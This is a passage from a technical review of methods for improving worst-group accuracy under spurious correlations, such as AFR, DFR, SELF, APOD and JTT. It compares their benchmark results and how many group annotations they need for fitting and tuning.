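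LaBonte and colleagues used upsampling in 2023, so their baseline was weak on the same two datasets where retraining helped. Hill and colleagues tested whether this explained the improvement by combining four versions of the first training (no balancing and the three methods above) with the same four versions of retraining. Without any class balancing, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or changed it by no more than one standard deviation. With class balancing, retraining brought a badly balanced network up to about the level of the best class-balanced one. Three combinations, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, beat every network without retraining by at least one standard deviation, but with 64 combinations, a few such results could be due to chance.

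So the "free lunch" mostly repairs a poorly balanced first training. It remains useful because refitting one layer takes little compute and is not prone to the same collapse. Zhang (2025) reaches the same conclusion about group balance in *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, but also worked on Hill and colleagues' paper, so this is not independent confirmation.

Group annotations do not prevent the collapse. When Hill and colleagues trained the whole network with balanced groups instead of balanced classes, upsampling and upweighting again sharply lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments.

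### Automatic feature reweighting

Class balancing cannot separate two groups in the same class, but the network's own mistakes can do so to some extent. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, used this idea to improve on class balancing. Their method, AFR, trains a network on 80 per cent of the training set in the standard way. It then retrains the last layer on the other 20 per cent, giving example $i$ the weight

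$$\mu_i\propto\frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$$

Here $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in the same class as example $i$, and $\hat p_i$ is the original network's probability for the correct class. The constant $\gamma$ controls how much more weight poorly predicted examples receive. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $\hat p_i=0.1$ has 30 times the weight of one with $\hat p_i=0.95$. With $\gamma=0$, AFR reduces to class-balanced retraining. A second constant controls the penalty for moving the new layer far from the old one.

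AFR needs held-out examples because the network makes few mistakes on examples it has memorised. On new examples, it does much worse on minority groups, so AFR upweights those groups. On Waterbirds, with $\gamma=4.4$, each group receives between 15 and 31 per cent of the weight, although the groups' shares of the data range from 1 to 73 per cent.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments (16 groups) | Chest X-rays |
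|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 4.4 |
| AFR | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 56.0 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 59.8 |

(In the chest X-ray task, the network has to detect pneumonia, and the spurious attribute is which of two sources the image came from.)

AFR's Waterbirds result is stronger than class-balanced retraining's, even though the score is lower, because AFR's retraining set came from the skewed training data and would have contained about 11 waterbirds on land. DFR scored about the same as AFR, 90.2 per cent, when it drew its balanced sets from the training data, so on Waterbirds the network's mistakes were about as useful for fitting as true group annotations.

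On CelebA, AFR fell six points short of DFR. The original network does poorly on blond women as well as blond men, and there are far more of the women, so most of the additional weight goes to them. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate network to find the best possible weights from the original network's predictions and the class labels, but those weights did not balance the groups either. With weights based on the true groups, retraining on the same photographs reached up to 86 per cent. Using group annotations for fitting therefore adds about four points over AFR on CelebA, compared with 13 over class balancing.

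Methods other than reweighting may also close that gap. Correct-N-Contrast (2022) trains a second network to give similar features to examples of the same class that the first network classified differently. It scored 88.8 per cent on CelebA, level with full annotation, but took more than six times as long as standard training. AFR took only 6 per cent longer than standard training.

Both methods use group annotations for tuning. For AFR, Qiu and colleagues chose $\gamma$, the penalty and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the annotated validation set. They found that five annotated Waterbirds images were enough for nearly the full improvement, while DFR fitted to the same five did worse than standard training. Five images are too few to measure accuracy on four groups reliably. AFR probably did well anyway because every value of $\gamma$ they tried between 0 and 30 improved on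 standard training, so even a poor choice would have helped.

Like Group DRO, AFR is vulnerable to wrong class labels. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the training labels on Waterbirds, AFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3 to 58.7 per cent. With 30 per cent flipped, it fell to 52.9 per cent. KNN-RAD, a retraining method designed for wrong labels, reached 68.9 per cent at that noise level.

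### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Many newer methods train without group annotations, but few avoid them altogether. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method in its comparison uses group information to select the final model, including those designed to work without it.

An exception is the method of Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*. They choose settings by the accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels. Their method first refits the last layer so that it gives each class $k$ an amount of evidence $e_k\ge 0$. It then computes an uncertainty

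$$u=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1)}$$

which is 1 when there is no evidence for any class and falls as evidence accumulates. Finally, it retrains the layer on class-balanced data, giving weight 1 to examples that the model classified correctly and weight $u$ to those it got wrong.

Because $u$ can never exceed 1, the formula as printed gives misclassified examples less weight, although Ye and colleagues describe it as giving them more. It gives the least weight to examples that the model got wrong with confidence, which is the opposite of what AFR does. Ye and colleagues' tests on CelebA show that both the class balancing and the penalties in their training objectives contribute to the result, so the weights may not be the main reason that the method works.

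The table compares the method with class-balanced retraining and with methods that use more annotations. The scores for LEIA (*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, 2026) and GIC, a 2024 method that infers groups, come from Jo and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Group annotations used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced retraining (2023) | None | 92.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 |
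| Evidential Alignment (2025) | None | 92.2 | 84.4 | 74.5 |
| AFR (2023) | Validation set, for tuning | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| GIC (2024) | Validation set | 86.3 | 89.4 | – |
| LEIA (2026) | Validation set | 90.7 | 85.0 | – |
| DFR (2022) | Validation set, for fitting and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |

Evidential Alignment improves on class balancing by about ten points on both CelebA and MultiNLI. It matches DFR on MultiNLI and comes within four points of it on CelebA. Some of this gain over class balancing may come from tuning, since LaBonte and colleagues did not tune their class-balancing method. Its Waterbirds score, like that of class-balanced retraining, comes from fitting on the validation set, whose backgrounds are balanced.

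Ye and colleagues also tested the method on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays in which the spurious attribute combines race and gender. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.6 per cent, compared with 72.7 for DFR and 22.0 for standard training, so group annotations made no clear difference there.

On the 16-group version of CivilComments, LEIA scored 72.9 per cent and GIC 72.5, both above the 69.9 published for Group DRO. This fits the earlier finding that group annotations add little to training on that dataset, though both methods still use the annotated validation set.

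*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags likely minority examples by how strongly a trained network reacts to small changes in the input. Giving the flagged examples more weight raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, even though it flagged about twice as many images as there were true minority examples. SSA's predicted groups also worked well despite containing many majority examples. The 80.8 per cent comes from a single run on one dataset and is about ten points below AFR's result.

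## Does choosing which examples to annotate help?

Choosing examples by a rule often works better than choosing them at random, but not reliably. In one experiment on Waterbirds, it reached the same accuracy as random choice with a fifth as many labels. But when LaBonte and colleagues finetuned a last layer on the four benchmarks, worst-group accuracy was only about 2.5 points higher on average with chosen examples than with random ones, and it was slightly lower on CivilComments.

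Both experiments used ordinary active learning, in which a rule picks examples from a large unlabelled pool and people record the class of each, but not its group. In the problem discussed so far, the class labels already exist and people record the spurious attribute. The two tasks overlap because both need examples in which the spurious attribute points to the wrong class. But the class label of a waterbird on land corrects the network directly, while a group annotation only lets the team give that image more weight. A rule that reduces the number of class labels needed therefore may not reduce the number of group annotations needed.

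### Choosing uncertain examples

Uncertainty sampling picks the examples for which the model gives its predicted class the lowest probability. A network that recognises both birds and backgrounds should be least certain when the two conflict, so this method may select minority examples without using group information.

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether choosing examples helps by finetuning a network on a small labelled set, then repeatedly labelling the pool images it was least certain about and retraining. On Waterbirds, this gave 11 points higher average accuracy than random choice on images with balanced backgrounds, and 25 points higher accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background. The method picked these mismatched images far more often than chance would, rather than simply picking more waterbirds,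 the rarer class. Training needed no validation set, so the gain did not depend on group annotations for tuning.

The gain was much smaller on a set of unedited photographs, where the network had to detect whether a person was present and the spurious attribute was a tree or a building. Uncertainty sampling raised accuracy there by two points and needed just over a third fewer labels.

Uncertainty sampling helped only pretrained networks. Those that started from random weights did no better with it than with random choice, and sometimes did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that a linear classifier could tell the four Waterbirds groups apart much better from a pretrained network's features than from those of a network without pretraining. This may explain the difference, since a network that doesn't represent both the bird and the background can't detect when the two conflict, and so won't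 be more uncertain about those examples.

A few chosen examples may also have little effect if the labelled set is already large. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labelled examples and added 500 more, in batches of 100. The new examples made up a tenth of the final data and so a tenth of the average loss. A large network can also memorise them without changing how it treats other examples.

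Chew and Wang's method, CAML, keeps each new batch separate. In its simplest form, it minimises

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta)+L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the average losses on the old and new examples and $\eta$ is the size of a training step. The second term is the loss on the new batch after one step of training on the old data. It favours parameters from which learning the old data also improves predictions on the new batch. In later rounds, the step follows the whole objective built up so far.

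The table shows accuracy in per cent on minority examples, which is not quite the same as worst-group accuracy. Each image in the Dominoes dataset combines a handwritten digit with a photograph. CoreSet picks examples that cover the feature space, and BADGE picks examples that are both uncertain and varied.

| How the 500 examples were chosen | Dominoes, ordinary training | Dominoes, CAML | CivilComments, ordinary training | CivilComments, CAML |
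|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 25.4 | 29.1 | 40.1 | 49.2 |
| Lowest confidence | 40.6 | 53.3 | 40.3 | 58.0 |
| CoreSet | 41.0 | 68.8 | 39.1 | 63.1 |
| BADGE | 40.5 | 54.9 | 40.3 | 62.7 |

With ordinary training, choosing which examples to annotate added about 15 points on Dominoes and nothing on CivilComments. With CAML, it added 24 to 40 points on Dominoes and 9 to 14 on CivilComments. How much choosing helps therefore depends heavily on the training method.

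The three rules chose batches that averaged 30 to 54 per cent minority examples, compared with 3.6 per cent for random choice. At those rates, finding 20 minority examples would take 37 to 67 annotations instead of about 560. The rates are much less favourable on other datasets, as the CelebA results below show.

Uncertainty can also mislead, because a network trained only to predict the class may discard features that distinguish a rare group and then be confident about examples unlike any it has seen. Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-Play*, address this by adding a second output that predicts whether an example belongs to an underrepresented group. Both outputs use the same features, so the network has to keep the features that distinguish rare examples.

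Training the second output directly requires a group annotation for every labelled example. When there are no annotations, Liu and colleagues instead train several models on different parts of the data. For each example, they measure how much predictions differ between the models that trained on it and those that did not. A large difference suggests that the example is hard to predict from the rest of the data, and therefore probably rare.

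They also tested the method on predicting income from census data and detecting toxic comments, again choosing which examples to give class labels. Adding the second output to existing active-learning methods increased the share of rare-group examples those methods found and improved the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy. The comparison was with other ways of choosing examples, so it does not measure the gain over random choice.

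### Selective last-layer finetuning

LaBonte and colleagues applied active learning to the last layer alone. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), saves a copy of the network after 10, 20 or 50 per cent of standard training. It then picks the $n$ held-out examples on which the predictions of this copy and the final network differ most. People label the class of each of these examples. SELF then finetunes the last layer on them, starting from its existing weights and sampling each class equally often.

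LaBonte and colleagues tried $n=20$, 100 and 500, and found that larger sets tended to work better except on MultiNLI. They say the method needs less than 3 per cent of the held-out class labels. This is true across the four datasets combined, where four sets of 500 make up 2.7 per cent of the 74,355 held-out examples. On CelebA alone, 500 is 5 per cent. On Waterbirds it is 500 of 600 images, so a random set of that size would contain mostly the same images as the chosen set.

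SELF reduces the number of class labels needed, not the number of group annotations. It still uses the group-annotated half of each validation set to choose $n$, the learning rate and the early copy.

### Why disagreement is larger on minority examples

A simple model shows why the two networks should disagree more about minority examples. Suppose there are two classes, written as $+1$ and $-1$, and the last layer computes

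$$f(x)=\alpha\,\phi_{\text{core}}(x)+\beta\,\phi_{\text{sp}}(x)+\text{other features}$$

where $\phi_{\text{core}}$ is a core feature and $\phi_{\text{sp}}$ a spurious one. The sign of $\phi_{\text{core}}$ always matches the class. The sign of $\phi_{\text{sp}}$ matches it in majority examples and is the opposite in minority examples.

LaBonte and colleagues assume that the final network and the early copy have the same features, give the other features the same weight, and have the same total $\alpha+\beta$. The networks can then differ only in how they divide this total between the core and spurious features. If one gives more weight to the spurious feature, it must give equally less to the core feature, so

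$$|f_{\text{final}}(x)-f_{\text{early}}(x)|=|\beta_{\text{final}}-\beta_{\text{early}}|\cdot|\phi_{\text{core}}(x)-\phi_{\text{sp}}(x)|$$

Let $c$ and $d$ be the absolute values of the two features. In a majority example the features have the same sign, so the last factor is $|c-d|$. In a minority example they have opposite signs, so the factor is $c+d$, which is larger by $2\min(c,d)$. With $c=1$ and $d=0.8$, the networks differ nine times as much on the minority example as on the majority example.

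The result holds regardless of which network relies more on the spurious feature. This helps on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell during standard training. Methods such as Just Train Twice depend on it rising, because they use an early model's mistakes to identify the minority groups.

The theorem compares only pairs of examples whose features are equally strong. Across a whole dataset, a majority example with a strong core feature and a weak spurious one can produce more disagreement than many minority examples do. If majority examples are a hundred times as common, they may still make up most of the chosen set.

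The theorem also uses total variation distance to measure disagreement, which for two classes is the difference between the predicted probabilities. The main experiments used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 72.9 per cent with total variation distance, compared with 83.9 per cent with KL divergence. Over the four datasets, total variation distance averaged 77.5 per cent, which was lower than the 79.2 per cent average for random choice.

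### Comparison with random choice

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs. CivilComments has four groups here.

| Last layer fitted to | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole held-out set, class-balanced | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 64.7 ± 1.1 |
| Random examples | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 4.0 |
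| Largest disagreement (SELF) | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 79.1 ± 2.1 | 70.7 ± 2.5 |
| Whole held-out set, group-balanced | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 87.0 ± 1.1 | 81.8 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 0.8 |

Choosing examples by disagreement did better than choosing them at random on three datasets and worse on CivilComments. With only three runs each, a standard t-test would not find any of the four differences significant. SELF also had more chances to find good settings. Its search covered 27 combinations, compared with nine for random choice, because it included three early copies as well as the set size and learning rate.

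SELF scored 10 points higher on CelebA than class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set, but finetuning on random examples achieved more than six of those points. Both SELF and random finetuning start from the existing weights and use group annotations for tuning, while class-balanced retraining does neither. One or both of these differences probably explain much of the improvement. On MultiNLI, random examples gained almost nothing, so the choice of examples may have mattered more there.

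Results varied less with SELF than with random choice on three of the datasets, with the largest difference on CelebA. This could help a team that can collect only one set of annotations, although three runs are too few to measure the variation well.

If SELF worked by finding minority examples, its gain should be largest on the datasets where it finds the most of them. The table shows the percentage of examples from the worst groups, which are the minority groups on Waterbirds, blond men on CelebA, toxic comments that mention an identity on CivilComments, and entailed or neutral pairs with a negation on MultiNLI.

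| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst groups in the held-out set | 50 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Worst groups in SELF's chosen set | 67 | 2 | 24 | 4 |
| Gain over random choice, in points | 1.9 | 3.7 | −1.4 | 5.7 |

On CivilComments, SELF more than tripled the worst group's share of the chosen set, to about a quarter, but did no better than random choice. This fits the earlier finding that class balancing provides nearly all of the improvement on that dataset. On CelebA, only 2 per cent of the chosen set were blond men, or about ten in 500, compared with about five in a random set of the same size, so finding more minority examples is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

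LaBonte and colleagues suggest that which examples are chosen also matters, and that uncertain ones may be more informative. Alternatively, SELF may have picked fewer blond women. Finetuning gives each class equal weight, so the share of men among the chosen blond people matters more than blond men's share of the whole set. The published percentages do not include the share of men among the chosen blond people.

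### Misclassified and difficult examples

A team that already has class labels could choose the held-out examples on which the network has the highest loss. When LaBonte and colleagues tried this instead of choosing at random, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.0 to 72.2 per cent on MultiNLI but fell from 80.5 to 62.7 per cent on CivilComments. Choosing the early copy's mistakes gave a similar pattern, at 73.3 and 65.8 per cent.

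About half of the misclassified CivilComments examples came from the worst group. The problem seems to be that the last layer could not learn the misclassified examples. After finetuning, it correctly classified only 0.4 per cent of the examples it had trained on, compared with 58 per cent when they were chosen by disagreement and 91 per cent when they were chosen at random. Examples with the largest losses tend to have wrong labels or content that the existing features do not capture, and retraining the last layer cannot fix either problem.

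However, failing to fit the chosen examples does not always do harm. On MultiNLI, the last layer also got almost all of them wrong, yet worst-group accuracy improved. Training on them may still have moved the weights in a useful direction.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied difficult examples more broadly. They used five scores and several selection rules to choose coresets, small subsets meant to train a model nearly as well as the full dataset, from ten datasets, and trained a whole network on each coreset. One score, EL2N, measures how far a trained network's predicted probabilities are from the correct class. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for subsets containing 40 per cent of the data.

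| Subset | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 58.9 | 77.4 | 60.5 |
| Most difficult by EL2N | 74.6 | 38.3 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Random, with groups as equal as possible | 83.3 | 71.1 | 72.0 | 57.6 |

Annotating the most difficult examples instead of random ones gained 16 points on Waterbirds but lost between 14 and 21 points on the other three benchmarks. It did better on five of the six remaining datasets and tied on the sixth, so testing only those six would have made difficulty look like a good way to choose examples.

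Results were less favourable for small subsets, which matter most for an annotation budget. On Waterbirds, the most difficult examples beat random ones only when the subset held more than about 10 per cent of the training set, or 480 images. A shortage of minority examples does not explain this, since the difficult subsets had the weakest link between class and background.

To separate difficulty from balance, Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of examples from each group and varied only which examples they chose. On Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car images, choosing the most difficult examples in each group gave worst-group accuracy about the same as or lower than choosing at random. Leaving out the hardest 3 per cent of the data helped in several of the smallest subsets, which suggests that mislabelled or highly unusual examples caused some of the drop in accuracy.

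A difficulty score can help annotators find rare groups. On Waterbirds, several scores ranked minority images well above chance. But the images ranked first may be poor ones to train on, so a team could use the score to search for minority examples and then leave out those with the very highest scores.

### Choosing examples for group annotation

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias with Limited Annotations*, tested choosing which examples to annotate when the class is known and people record the group. Their work is on fairness, so the attribute is sensitive, such as gender, race or age, and may be related to the outcome. Each combination of class and attribute is again a group.

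Their method, APOD, keeps the network's features fixed and trains only a small classifier on top. It starts with fewer than ten annotations and adds one at a time:

1. Train a second classifier on the annotated examples to predict the sensitive attribute of all the others.
2. Use these predictions to estimate the main classifier's accuracy on each group, and pick the group that falls furthest below the average for its class.
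3. Within that predicted group, pick the example whose features lie furthest from those of any annotated example, and ask a person for its attribute.
4. Retrain the main classifier with a penalty on differences between the attribute's two values in true and false positive rates.

The third step avoids annotating near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues support the design with an upper bound on the difference in loss between people with different values of the attribute. One term in the bound falls as the worse-off side gains annotated examples, and another falls as those examples cover that side's feature space better. The bound uses only the smaller of the two terms, so it does not prove that a team needs both steps. But in a test on medical data, leaving out either step made the results clearly less fair.

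Wang and colleagues report needing annotations for less than 3 per cent of each dataset, and for 0.4 per cent of a set of loan records. They chose the final classifier using predicted attributes for the validation set, so the choice needed no further annotations.

At equal accuracy, APOD was fairer on all six tasks than a model trained with the same penalty on randomly chosen annotations. Two of the tasks used CelebA photographs. Annotating a random set all at once gave almost the worst results of any method compared. On the census and loan data, APOD also levelled off at a better result, and with fewer annotations, than choosing random examples one at a time. APOD's results were comparable to those of Group DRO with every annotation.

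This is better evidence than the SELF experiments for choosing which examples to annotate, because people annotate the attribute itself and the random baseline uses the same training method. But Wang and colleagues measured gaps in error rates rather than worst-group accuracy. A classifier can close such a gap by doing worse on the better-off group, so the size of APOD's advantage is a poor guide to how much worst-group accuracy would rise.

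APOD's use of predicted groups could save many annotations on a dataset such as CelebA. By the earlier estimate, about 39 per cent of the photographs that SSA's predictor labels as blond men at its smallest budget do show blond men. Finding 20 more blond men would take about 52 annotations within that predicted group, compared with about 340 among all blond people. But the predictor itself used 993 annotations, and the search would miss the quarter of photographs of blond men that the predictor mislabels as women, which may be the most useful for training the classifier.

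### Choosing among known groups

Some work on active sampling assumes that the learner can request an example from any group. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) describes a simple algorithm that, at each step, draws a labelled example from the group with the highest loss and updates the model. A faster version reweights the groups instead, and after $T$ steps the gap between its worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) looks for the mixture of groups whose best classifier has the lowest worst-group loss, and uses the data collected so far to decide which group to sample next.

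Like on-demand sampling, these methods do not help when an example's group is unknown until it is annotated. The $T$ in the $1/T$ rate counts training steps, which can reuse the same annotated example, so the rate doesn't give the number of annotations.

Rittler and Chaudhuri study a learner that knows the groups and can look at unlabelled examples from each one before choosing which to request class labels for. A standard strategy is to keep a set of promising classifiers and request labels only for examples on which they disagree. With a single population, these labels are enough to rank the classifiers, because they all make the same mistakes on the remaining examples.

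It can fail for worst-group error. In an example by Rittler and Chaudhuri, two classifiers disagree on half of each of two groups:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: error where they disagree | 25% | 34% |
| Group 2: error where they disagree | 33% | 0% |
| Group 1: error where they agree | 0% | 0% |
| Group 2: error where they agree | 50% | 50% |
| Worst-group error overall | 42% | 25% |

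B is clearly better overall, because both classifiers make many mistakes on the group 2 examples where they agree. If we compare them only on the examples where they disagree, A looks slightly better, with a highest group error of 33 per cent against 34 for B.

Their algorithm therefore also labels some examples on which the classifiers agree. This is fairly cheap, because all the remaining classifiers have the same error there and one estimate serves for all of them. When some classifier has almost no error on any group, the number of labels is of order

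$$dG\,\theta^2\log^2(1/\varepsilon)+\frac{G\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Choosing groups without choosing examples takes about $(d+G)/\varepsilon^2$ labels, where, as before, $d$ measures the flexibility of the classifiers, $G$ is the number of groups and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted excess error. Choosing examples removes the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ from the part that depends on $d$, but multiplies that part by $G\theta^2$. The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ is small if the region where the remaining classifiers disagree shrinks quickly as the learner narrows them down.

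Whether this is a good exchange depends on $\theta$. For linear classifiers on features spread evenly over a sphere, $\theta$ grows as $\sqrt d$. Ignoring constants, with 2,048 features and four groups, the bound improves on $(d+G)/\varepsilon^2$ only if the permitted error is below about 0.2 per cent. Real features could be much more favourable, but the theorem does not guarantee fewer annotations at the error rates common on these benchmarks.

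### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

A decisive test for group annotations would start every method from the same trained network and the same pool of examples, with minority groups as rare as in the training data. The Waterbirds validation set would be unsuitable because half of its images have mismatched backgrounds. Each method would get the same total number of annotations, counting its first random sample.

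The methods would also have to use their annotations the same way and try the same number of settings. Otherwise a gain from CAML's training or SELF's larger search could be mistaken for a gain from choosing better examples. The baselines should include random choice within the rare class, since it requires no model and already finds blond men with far fewer annotations.

The experiments would need many more than three runs, each with a newly drawn starting sample. If results varied as much as they did for SELF and random choice on CelebA, each method would need about 24 runs to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 3.7 points. The experiments could also show whether a better rule finds more minority examples or more useful ones, by reporting how many minority examples each method found and adding a version with the same number of randomly chosen examples from each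 group.

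## How many group annotations do tuning and testing need?

Tuning can work with very few group annotations. Just Train Twice (JTT) did as well with about 120 annotated Waterbirds images as with 1,199, and some methods lost no more than about three points when their developers tuned them without any. Testing needs more, because measuring an accuracy of 88 per cent with a standard error of two points takes about 264 annotated examples from the rarest group.

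### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Average accuracy hardly changes when a model improves on a rare group. Blond men make up 0.9 per cent of the CelebA validation set, so raising accuracy on them from 40 to 80 per cent adds less than 0.4 points to the average. Methods that achieve such a rise usually lower the average by more than that because they do worse on the other groups. JTT's average accuracy on CelebA was 88.0 per cent, compared with 95.6 for standard training, so anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick standard training, even though it is much less accurate on the minority group.

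Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tuned three methods both ways in *Just Train Twice*. None of the methods uses group annotations for training. CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the fraction of examples that the model currently fits worst. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to the examples that the biased network fits poorly. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

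| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned by average accuracy, all three methods did worse than standard training tuned by worst-group accuracy, which scored 72.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 47.2 per cent on CelebA. Tuning by average accuracy tended to select weaker regularisation and longer training, which lead a large network to memorise its rare examples.

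### Just Train Twice with fewer validation annotations

In its second round of training, JTT gives more weight to the examples that a first network misclassifies after $T$ passes through the data. On CelebA, the first network misclassified 95 per cent of the blond men, though they made up only 9 per cent of the examples it got wrong. Worst-group accuracy depends a good deal on $T$. On Waterbirds, it was high when $T$ was between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. If the first network trains for too long, it fits nearly every example, which leaves few misclassified examples to give more weight.

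Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on smaller and smaller parts of each validation set. The counts below are all the group annotations JTT used. The expected numbers of waterbirds on land and of blond men are in brackets.

| Share of validation annotations | Waterbirds: images annotated | Waterbirds: accuracy | CelebA: images annotated | CelebA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,199 (133) | 86.7 | 19,867 (182) | 81.1 |
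| 20% | about 240 (27) | 84.0 | about 3,970 (36) | 81.1 |
| 10% | about 120 (13) | 86.9 | about 1,990 (18) | 81.1 |
| 5% | about 60 (7) | 76.0 | 993 (9) | 82.2 |

(The caption in the paper places the drop at 5 per cent on CelebA, but the numbers show it on Waterbirds.)

The pattern is uneven because tuning picks one model from a list of candidates. A smaller validation set affects accuracy only when it changes which model is picked, and accuracy can then jump in either direction. The three identical CelebA results suggest that the same settings were picked each time. At 5 per cent, a different model seems to have been picked, and it happened to score 1.1 points higher on the test set, which amounts to two more of the 180 blond men classified correctly.

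On Waterbirds, the budget alone could explain the fall to 76.0 per cent, but not the dip at 20 per cent followed by a recovery at 10 per cent. Suppose that one model is right on 87 per cent of waterbirds on land and another on 76 per cent. If their errors were independent, the worse model would score at least as well as the better one on seven such images 43 per cent of the time. Real models tend to fail on the same images, which makes them somewhat easier to rank. Still, a different 60 images might well have led to a better choice, and the table has only one result for each budget. It shows that tuning on 120 images can succeed, but finding the point at which tuning becomes unreliable would take many random samples of each size.

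### Tuning with six images

LaBonte and colleagues reduced the annotations further, to 1 per cent of half the validation set, which left six annotated images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. They used the annotations to tune SELF, which finetunes the last layer on examples where two networks disagree, and to retrain the last layer in DFR. SELF kept more of its accuracy than DFR when annotations were very scarce.

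SELF had too few annotated images to measure worst-group accuracy well. Six random images from the Waterbirds validation set have about an even chance of including no waterbird on land, and 99 CelebA photographs have a 40 per cent chance of including no blond man. SELF probably succeeded because most of the settings were reasonable, as with AFR and its five annotated images, so a nearly random choice among them did little harm.

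SELF also has more training data in this comparison, because it can finetune on up to 500 examples with class labels but no group annotations, while DFR has to fit a whole layer to the six or 99 group-annotated examples. A bad choice of settings can lower performance by at most the difference between the best and worst models on the list, but a model with a layer fitted to six images can perform worse than the model without retraining.

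Using annotations only for tuning loses its advantage as their number grows. With about 60 annotated Waterbirds images, the SSA method of Nam and colleagues, which also learns from the annotations, scored 11 points higher than JTT. A team with a handful of annotations may do best to use them only to choose between models, while one with several dozen should probably fit a model to them.

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) counts the annotations used for both fitting and tuning. Its experiments sample 15 per cent of the CelebA validation set (about 2,980 photographs, including some 27 blond men) and 3 per cent of the CivilComments validation set. They use one part of each sample to train a model to predict the spurious attribute and the other part for tuning. The competing methods get the same two parts, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

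### Tuning without group annotations

Class labels alone can guide tuning. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to stopping when worst-group accuracy was highest.

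| Stop at | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert | MetaShift | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 6.1 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Highest average accuracy | 18.6 | 13.7 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy avoids most of the loss that comes from selecting them by average accuracy. The remaining loss averages 1.8 points but varies widely. On CelebA, its standard deviation was 6.3 points, so some models lost far more than five points.

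The loss is larger on CelebA because blond men make up so little of the blond class that raising their accuracy by ten points raises the class's accuracy by only 0.6 points. Worst-class accuracy is still useful there because blond hair is rare, which lowers accuracy for both blond men and blond women, so settings that help one group tend to help the other.

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, used the third rule in the table. Their method, BAM, resembles JTT, but gives every training example an extra adjustable term during the first stage. This term can absorb the hard examples, so the network itself learns mainly the easy ones. BAM then continues training the same network with more weight on its mistakes. To tune it without group annotations, they minimise

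$$\text{ClassDiff}=\frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\text{Acc}(i)-\text{Acc}(j)\big|$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\text{Acc}(i)$ is the validation accuracy on class $i$. They prove that if all the groups' accuracies lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, ClassDiff is at most $\varepsilon$.

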